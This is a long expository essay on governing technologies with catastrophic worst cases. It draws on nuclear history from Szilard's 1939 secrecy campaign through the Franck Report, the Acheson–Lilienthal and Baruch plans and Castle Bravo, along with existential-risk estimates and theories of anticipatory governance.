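# Nuclear technology and synthetic biology as precedents for governing technologies with catastrophic worst cases

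## Dual-use technology, worst cases and the timing of rules

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge, materials or equipment can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear technology and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, are the leading examples. Nuclear physics led to nuclear power, cancer treatments and the atomic bomb. Biologists have altered microbes to make cheap insulin and new vaccines, and the same skills could produce a disease worse than any in nature. Scientists first tried to restrain nuclear research in 1939 and gene splicing in the 1970s, and governments have since added treaties, inspections, licences and funding bans. People who want rules for newer technologies, such as artificial intelligence, now look to these efforts for precedents.

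Some rules came after an accident or an attack, and others came before any harm. This timing matters a great deal when a technology could kill a large share of humanity.

### How each technology serves both ends

Nuclear energy comes from fission. When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor holds this reaction steady, so that on average one neutron from each fission causes another fission. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies until the material blows itself apart.

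Civilian and military nuclear programs overlap in their materials as much as in their physics. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors, and the same kind of plant can enrich it further to the 90% or so typical of weapons. Reaching reactor grade takes more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A running reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can also be used in bombs and which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. A country that makes and reprocesses its own reactor fuel is therefore most of the way to producing the explosive material for a bomb, whatever its intentions.

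Beneficial and dangerous uses overlap even more closely in biology. Since the early 1970s biologists have been able to move genes from one organism into another, and drug makers use bacteria altered this way to produce human insulin. Chemists can also build DNA from scratch, and companies now make and ship it to customers who send a genetic sequence as text. These customers don't need a sample of the organism that a gene came from. This saves vaccine laboratories months, but it also removes an obstacle for someone who wants a dangerous gene and could never have obtained the sample.

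Nuclear technology is also easier to police than synthetic biology. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large, identifiable plants, as Bostrom (2002) points out in *Existential Risks*. Rosner, in his *Preface* to an American Academy of Arts and Sciences study of dual-use governance, notes that governments broadly agree on restricting access to the technology behind nuclear weapons. No such agreement exists in biology, where many scientists oppose any limit on access to research or on its publication. Investigators can sometimes trace radioactive material to its origin, but tracing a pathogen is much harder. Rosner also warns that rare capabilities become common over time and can then no longer be regulated. That applies to both fields, though making a pathogen requires nothing as conspicuous as an enrichment plant.

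### The worst cases and their probability

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Bostrom, who distinguished global, terminal risks from terrible ones that humanity could recover from.

A reactor accident falls well below that line. Its effects are regional. The worst one, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may shorten some 4,000 more lives, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Bostrom sees no chance of a reactor destroying the planet. He worries about reactors because peaceful nuclear technology is hard to keep from becoming weapons technology, and large arsenals on high alert carry a risk of accidental war.

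His candidates for existential catastrophe in the two fields are all-out nuclear war, with the climatic cooling ("nuclear winter") that might follow, and a genetically engineered pathogen. He excludes a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high and treats mass suffering on a planetary scale as a lesser class of disaster. The objection is fair when deciding what deserves attention, since a rule that prevents a hundred million deaths is worth having even if it does nothing about extinction. The high bar is still useful for singling out disasters that humanity could not survive and learn from.

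Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident through probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of the failures that lead to it. Nobody has a comparable model for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so published estimates of their likelihood are judgements. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave his in *The Precipice* (2020). *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes the largest organised attempt to estimate these risks, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-run questions.

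| Estimate | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020): existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | about 3% |
| Superforecasters (2022): human population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.074% | about 0.01%, counting natural pathogens too |
| Superforecasters (2022): more than 10% of humans die within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 0.8% |

Ord and the median superforecaster nearly agree on nuclear war, but their estimates for pathogens differ by a factor of about 300. Part of that gap arises because Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, but this difference in definition seems unlikely to explain most of it. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong (2015) gave a lower figure for nuclear war, a 0.005% chance of what they called an "infinite impact" by 2115.

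The two groups in the tournament disagreed too. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, against 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster, according to the organisers' summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger describes the convergence after months of argument as minimal. Nobody has a track record at forecasting extinction, and the pathogen figures deserve particular caution. Those questions were asked in surveys before and after the main tournament, and only seven specialists in biological risk completed the second survey.

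So the estimates do not establish whether an engineered pandemic is a remote possibility or one of the main threats of the century. They do justify at least some concern about catastrophic risks, since even the more sceptical group put the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity at about one in 25.

### Early ignorance, late entrenchment

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the basic difficulty with timing, which he called the dilemma of control. To avoid a technology's harms, people need to know what they are and be able to change the technology. Early on, people could change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, firms, jobs and habits have grown up around it, making it hard to change. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a line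 quoted by *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on technology policy constantly cite the dilemma but mostly ignore what Collingridge proposed to do about it. He advised societies to stay able to correct mistakes by keeping several options open, preferring technologies that come in small units with low fixed costs, and choosing those whose errors show up quickly and cost little to fix. He also thought people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. Nuclear power was one of his cautionary cases because of its large units, long lead times and specialised infrastructure.

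*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests Collingridge's dilemma against later experience and finds the tension real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Nuclear power, which Collingridge thought the clearest example, turned out to combine poor knowledge with strong control. There were few plants, competent organisations ran them, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Knowledge was even poorer, but control stronger, in two disputes over laboratory work. The first was about the earliest gene-splicing experiments, and the second was about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property and becomes contentious when it makes pathogens more dangerous. In both cases, public agencies controlled the funding, the researchers mostly knew one another, and a moratorium, or temporary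 halt, was feasible.

That article acknowledges that when a catastrophe was unlikely to begin with, no one can tell from its absence whether good management or luck prevented it. The article also lists synthetic biology among the fields so loosely defined that regulators struggle to write rules for them, which suggests that control may weaken as work spreads beyond a small circle of funded laboratories.

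### Capacity in place of prediction

Reactive governance means making or tightening rules after an accident, attack or surprise has shown the need. Anticipatory governance means making rules, or building the capacity to make them, before the harm has occurred. David Guston, an American political scientist, accepts that nobody can predict where a technology will go, but he doesn't think this is much of an objection to anticipatory governance. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston (2014) defines it as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" for managing new technologies while that is still possible. This capacity consists of foresight about plausible outcomes, engagement with the public, and the integration of social research with laboratory work.

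Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, borrows a simple distinction between prediction and anticipation from market traders. Predicting means believing that something will happen, while anticipating means being ready for what might happen and having a plan. For example, a town can prepare for fires by running a fire brigade without predicting which house will burn.

Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, uses the cases of two chemists to argue that people can usefully prepare for a plausible outcome long before they can demonstrate it. Michael Polanyi held in 1962 that society cannot steer science because science advances by unpredictable steps. As evidence, he said that during a radio broadcast in January 1945, months before the atomic bomb, a listener had asked about the technical uses of relativity and neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of any. Guston checked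 the transcript and found the anecdote inaccurate. The listener had asked whether relativity made "any practical difference", and Polanyi had answered that in the long run the difference might be profound, though he meant people's conception of the world and did not mention technology. The other chemist, Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity, had been worrying about atomic weapons since about 1915, without knowing how anyone would release the energy.

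Soddy's story proves less than Guston might like. Soddy saw the danger, but seeing it made no difference. He could not persuade the public or his fellow scientists, and his scientific reputation collapsed. If anything, his case shows why Guston emphasizes capacity, because a warning needs institutions that can receive it and act on it. Guston's modern example is also modest. The United States funded two centres to study the social side of nanotechnology, with roughly $25 million over ten years, while such research received less than one percent of federal spending on the field.

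Others have since made the same case for standing institutions. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) argues for permanent international frameworks instead of a new negotiation for each invention, citing eight years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that produced almost no common ground. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 29 European specialists on AI policy, who agreed that lasting regulation depends more on enforcement than on its original scope or technical detail.

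Bostrom gives a more drastic reason for acting early. People learned to manage fires, car crashes and epidemics by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe would allow no second trial. He concludes that societies cannot handle such risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, and must pay for prevention based on foresight alone. He expects them to do too little, since every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it contributes. He also concedes that foresight does not guarantee prevention, since people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

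Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct is good when the mistakes are survivable. For an engineered pandemic, the only part of his advice that still applies is the most restrictive one, to avoid decisions that nobody can take in small steps. Many hazards, however, produce small accidents from some of the same causes as large ones, and people can reduce this problem by learning from the small ones.

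### What small accidents can teach

Take an invented hazard. Each year it has a 10% chance of a small accident and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. After every small accident regulators write new rules, which halve both chances. On average the first small accident arrives after ten years. The next, now at 5% a year, takes twenty more, and the one after that would take forty. If each phase lasts exactly its average length, fifty years look like this:

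| Years | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 11–30 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 31–50 | 0.025% | 0.5% |

The total is about 2.5%. Without any learning, fifty years at 0.1% carry a risk of about 5%. (If the accidents fall at random instead of on schedule, the figure with learning is slightly lower, about 2.3%.)

Learning halves the danger here, which is a substantial benefit, but it slows down as it succeeds. Rules that halve the yearly risk also double the wait for the next lesson, so every completed phase adds the same 1% risk of catastrophe. Regulators could infer very little from a clean record, because even without learning, the chance of a half-century without catastrophe is about 95%.

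If there are no small accidents, people learn nothing before the first catastrophe, and the risk stays at 5% until then. This is the case Bostrom describes. Real hazards seldom match it exactly, because people can also learn from near misses, which are events that could have become catastrophes but did not. They learn only if somebody notices the near misses, reports them and changes something as a result.

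If each set of rules takes effect five years after the accident that prompted it, and regulators learn nothing new from accidents in the meantime, the fifty-year risk in the example rises from 2.5% to 3%. If the rules take effect at once but halve only the small accidents, without changing the causes of the catastrophe, the safety record improves as much as in the original example, but the risk of catastrophe is still about 5%.

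The same arithmetic suggests four questions about any real rule, including what event or finding triggered it and how long the lag was between the trigger and the rule.

Rules differ in what they control. Some govern materials, such as the safeguards under which the International Atomic Energy Agency counts and inspects nuclear material to check that no one diverts it to weapons. Others require containment, meaning physical barriers or weakened organisms that keep a hazardous agent from spreading. Others govern sales, such as synthesis screening, in which a supplier checks an order for DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before shipping. It also matters a lot whether a rule comes with verification, meaning inspection, measurement or testing that shows whether people follow it.

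A rule can do everything its drafters intended and still not address the worst case. Strict reactor licensing, for example, may prevent a meltdown without stopping a government from taking plutonium from the used fuel. *Social Control of Technological Risks* names the diversion of nuclear material to weapons as one of the most serious risks that remain unresolved despite the industry's good safety record.

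## 1939–1946: Physicists foresee the bomb and try to control it

Physicists tried to control nuclear weapons before anyone had shown that a chain reaction would work. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who fled Nazi Germany for England in 1933, was the most persistent. That year he thought of a neutron chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, though he did not yet know which element could sustain the reaction.

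In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Senior British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent on his chain reaction for money. They also thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. Szilard complained that action would seem premature to most people until it was too late to act, the dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980.

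### The campaign to keep fission secret

Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the news reached Szilard in New York the next month. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep the answer secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told him "Nuts!" In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Both men considered themselves cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

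On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he correctly expected to look for neutrons from fission. He explained the danger and said a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and after a long argument Fermi agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. Szilard and his friends, several of them refugees, then spent three weeks recruiting other physicists. Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris and Patrick Blackett in Britain, and Blackett promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted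 a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to protect each author's claim to priority but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts.

Joliot-Curie refused. "Question studied my opinion is to publish now," he cabled in early April. His reasons were mostly sensible. He believed in open science, and he could hardly imagine every laboratory keeping to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. If rivals published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which he expected long before any weapon. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already reported the crucial neutrons. Weart thinks the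 French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read the paper and alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Secrecy began in America a year later, in early 1940, when Szilard held back his own paper on how a reactor might work. He had helped bring about the government's uranium committee by getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, but the committee would do nothing to restrict publication. An admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Then in June the *Physical Review*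 printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step of that process, written by two scientists who had not noticed its connection with fission.

Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had meanwhile become chairman of a small uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council, and he wrote to the editors of scientific journals on his own initiative. They agreed to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest privately, with a promise of eventual publication under the original date. Within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

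Physicists took eighteen months from the discovery of fission to agree to restrict publication, and Germany's defeat of France did more to change their minds than Szilard's arguments. The scheme needed no law or inspectors because nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few editors. It restricted only publication, and the research continued, as Szilard intended, because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

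### Whether secrecy slowed the German project

The best argument that this secrecy was valuable involves a measurement of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water does this well but was extremely scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get, and in spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, persuaded him to agree.

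The following January, Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water from then on, never got enough of it, and never built a working reactor. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

For *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth translated the German wartime reports and recalculated both sides' measurements with modern data. Their findings greatly weaken this story. Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The absorption figures below are in millibarns, which measure how large a target each atom presents to a passing neutron.

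| Material | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |
| Graphite made for Fermi's first reactor, 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Speer graphite, American, 1942 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary American commercial graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Siemens graphite, the purest in Germany | 7.7 | 6.6 |

A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 millibarns, so the Siemens graphite was barely usable even in theory. A reactor built from it would have been impractically large.

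Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen identified the boron in the graphite within months of Bothe's test. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged impurities but still rejected graphite, because German industry could not make it any purer. The best raw material was petroleum coke, and American supplies had stopped in January 1940. Coke of every kind was scarce, and the steel industry needed it. The Americans were lucky to find an unusually clean coke in Pennsylvania, and they then gave the graphite order the highest priority in the war economy.

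The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's figure that carbon was worth purifying, which Hanle's work soon suggested anyway. Learning this a year earlier might have helped them somewhat, but they would still have lacked the coke they needed.

Katja Grace reached a similar view of the whole campaign in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

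In the Soviet Union, secrecy seems to have backfired. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that the bomb was a serious prospect, and pressed Moscow harder. By 1940 every nuclear physicist in the world knew about fission, so they could draw conclusions when papers on it suddenly stopped appearing.

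### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the atmosphere, so if each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction could spread around the Earth.

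Hans Bethe thought almost immediately that this was wrong, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took it seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. Compton later wrote that they agreed to abandon the bomb unless calculations ruled out the danger, because even Nazi rule was better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

The fullest surviving version of the calculation is report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Teller and their colleague C. Marvin wrote up in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded. It compares the energy that fusion adds to hot air with the energy the air loses. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse release about 17 million electronvolts, roughly four million times what a carbon atom yields when it burns. Collisions pass this energy on to electrons. Hot electrons give off radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus,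 and the radiation carries energy out of the heated region. Fusion and radiation both increase with the square of the air's density, so density cancels out and the comparison depends on temperature:

*safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion*

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate they considered implausibly high. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, on the order of a thousand times hotter than an exploding fission bomb. Only a bomb larger than a thousand cubic metres could reach such a temperature, and the electrons would then lose still more energy by colliding with light, enough to make a chain reaction impossible.

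The margin of 1.6 against destroying all life on Earth applies only under deliberately unfavourable assumptions and at a temperature that no planned bomb could approach. The physicists' own doubts were about the model. They conceded that a more complicated form of burning might sustain itself, and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. A safety factor can absorb errors in a calculation's inputs, but it doesn't protect against a process that the calculation leaves out. Castle Bravo's designers left out such a process in 1954, and the bomb exploded with two and a half times its predicted force.

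Bethe recalled in 1991 that physicists knew before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945 that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). He was right about the physics, but the way the decision was made is harder to defend. Oppenheimer, Compton and a few colleagues, all of whom were working to build the bomb, judged the risk acceptable. When officials in Washington came across the question, they sent it back to the same physicists. Nobody asked an independent scientist, a legislature or another country, and the project's secrecy left no way to do so. Before Trinity, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy all life. When James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash, he briefly thought it had.

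### The Franck Report

By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had solved most of its technical problems, and its scientists had time to discuss what nuclear energy would mean after the war. According to the *CERN Courier*, they tried to warn policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret. A committee of seven that included Szilard completed the best-known of these warnings on 11 June 1945. Its chair, James Franck, was a Nobel laureate and a refugee from Germany.

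Franck's committee argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and no country could monopolise uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. This race would leave the United States badly exposed, because so much of its population and industry was concentrated in a few cities. The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It thought that the United States would lose the trust it needed to negotiate international control if it launched a surprise attack on Japan.

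The forecast was very good. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

The Franck Report had almost no effect on the decision to use the bomb. On 1 June the committee advising the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck took his report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. Four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, did consider a demonstration, but they reported on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war. Stimson's committee reaffirmed its advice five days later. There is no good evidence that President Truman saw the Franck Report.

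Officials had already heard much of this. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. That September, Conant and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. The forecast did not change the decision, even though senior people had made it and the right official had received it. Stimson's advisers cared much more about ending the war within weeks than about an arms race in the 1950s.

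### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

After Hiroshima, international control quickly went from a marginal idea to official policy. In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked a group of consultants to write a detailed plan, which they finished in March. The group included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency.

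The consultants first considered inspection and concluded that it could not work alone. If governments kept their own enrichment plants and large reactors, inspectors would have to show that nobody was diverting material from these dual-use plants. The inspectors would usually know less than the engineers they were watching, and few able scientists would want to spend a career as policemen.

So the consultants divided nuclear work by how close it brought a country to building a bomb. They classed uranium mining, enrichment, large-scale plutonium production and research on nuclear explosives as dangerous. They considered other work safe, including making isotopes for medicine, running small research reactors, and generating power from "denatured" fuel, which they believed nobody could readily use in a weapon.

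A new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run all dangerous nuclear operations in every country. Governments and companies could do the safe work under its licence. This would make cheating much easier to detect, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant that the authority didn't own would itself be a violation. Inspectors would not have to guess at a government's intentions or trace small losses from a lawful plant. The authority would also carry out advanced research, including weapons research, so that its staff would recognise new routes to a bomb.

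A government could still seize the authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not claim that the United Nations could prevent this. They proposed to spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that others would have facilities to fall back on. No government would have finished bombs, so one that seized a plant would need time to make them, and the seizure would warn everyone else. Countries could therefore join without trusting one another's promises, provided they were confident of detecting a breach early enough to respond. In a later history of the plan, Los Alamos National Laboratory also stresses that enforcement relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

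This plan addressed the worst case directly, since it would have left no government with a nuclear arsenal. But it had two serious weaknesses. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing does not work as the consultants believed, so some of the "safe" activities were less safe than they looked. The plan would also have taken effect in stages, and the United States would have given up its bombs at the end, with no date by which it had to stop making more.

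### Baruch's changes and the Soviet counter-proposal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present American policy to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to deliver somebody else's plan and obtained the power to change it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) quotes the speech and calls the plan revolutionary. Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later.

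| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and other dangerous plants | International authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| Mining and refining | Authority | Private industry, under inspection or licence | Governments |
| Response to a breach | Early warning, so that others can act | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Penalties under each country's own law |
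| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| American bombs | Handed over last, with no date | Handed over last, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |

Any permanent member of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union and the United States, could veto its decisions. Baruch thought it essential to remove the veto, since a permanent member that broke the rules could otherwise block its own punishment. But the only real punishment for a great power would have been war, and governments could go to war whatever the council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think the veto probably had no strategic value, even though it became a focus of the dispute.

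The order of the stages mattered more. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided in the Soviet Union's favor, because it required the Americans to disarm within months and gave them no way to check that others were not building bombs.

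Historians disagree about whether Baruch was sincere. The introduction to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. The historian Shane Maddock suspects that Baruch designed it as propaganda. Baruch's sincerity may have made little practical difference, because by mid-1946 Truman's administration had given up hope of agreement and both governments were negotiating mainly so that the other would be blamed for failure. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

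### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan's failure as overdetermined, meaning that each of several causes was probably enough on its own. They do not think better negotiators or clearer policymaking would have saved it.

One cause was Joseph Stalin, who committed the Soviet Union fully to its own bomb after August 1945, did not seem greatly frightened by an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Historians of Soviet policy generally doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

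American support was also weak. The army was shrinking, and many officials saw the bomb as the only thing that could stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Officials who believed this had little reason to trade the bomb away in 1946. Franck's committee and Bush and Conant had correctly expected the monopoly to be much shorter.

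Even if both governments had wanted an agreement and negotiated reasonably, they would have faced a further problem, because the information needed to verify compliance could also be used to choose bombing targets. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed the location of every important Soviet nuclear plant, exposing them to attack by American bombers. If Moscow had limited inspections enough to keep the plants safe, Washington could not have been sure that the Soviets were complying.

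It is easy in hindsight to call an outcome "overdetermined", and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that they are studying a single case in which the Soviet side is much less well documented than the American one. They can imagine a different outcome only if something large had changed, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries being equally strong. Their argument is most convincing for the summer of 1946. It is harder to say what would have happened if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice in 1944, before either side had seen the bomb used. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so Stalin would have learned little about the weapon from an American approach, although he might have learned something about American intentions.

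Still, the United States formally offered to give up the bomb only ten months after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the idea got so far, and they credit the shock of the new weapon, the recent terrible war and the public standing of the scientists. The same shock had pushed Stalin to speed up his own programme, so he became least likely to accept international control just when Americans were most willing to consider it.

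After the talks failed, some prominent people in the United States and Britain argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a threat of war. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where most of the targets were. In 1957, governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946 and left both the dangerous plants and the bombs under national control.

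## 1954–2026: Limits on nuclear weapons after fallout and crises

After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build hydrogen bombs, which use fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Governments later agreed to limit some nuclear dangers one at a time, often after something had gone wrong.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen device, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers' model neglected the contribution of one, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

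Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo to show how a serious calculation by able physicists can fail even when they understand the underlying theory. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they give the chance on the assumption that their own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

*P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)*

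A report might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk from that possibility alone is one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Errors can also make a report too pessimistic, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it.

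Nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed, so the formula can't give a reliable figure. But it shows why the wartime calculation that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere needed independent checking. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting such a calculation with separate arguments that would still hold if it failed.

Bravo is a less clear example than it first appears, because its designers had warned that the yield could be high. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013) cites a telegram, sent eleven days before the test, in which they gave an upper limit of 15 megatons. They did not expect the yield to be that high but said safety planners should allow for it. The scientific commander had already used an even higher figure to set aircraft distances, which may have saved lives.

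Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the expected yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of roughly similar size. Bravo exploded on a coral reef and threw up pulverised coral, which came down as radioactive dust. The two men worked for Los Alamos, which designed the device, and for a Pentagon agency, so they were not disinterested. But a later Soviet test supports their point about the reef. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb whose fireball never touched the ground, and it produced much less fallout than Bravo, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The planners' generous upper limit on the yield did not protect the islanders, because the planners were also wrong about where the fallout would go.

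The fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away, within hours. American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, but only about two days later. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders much higher, at about 665. The testing task force had not evacuated Rongelap before Bravo, although in 1952 it had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before the first large hydrogen explosion. No fallout reached that atoll in 1952.

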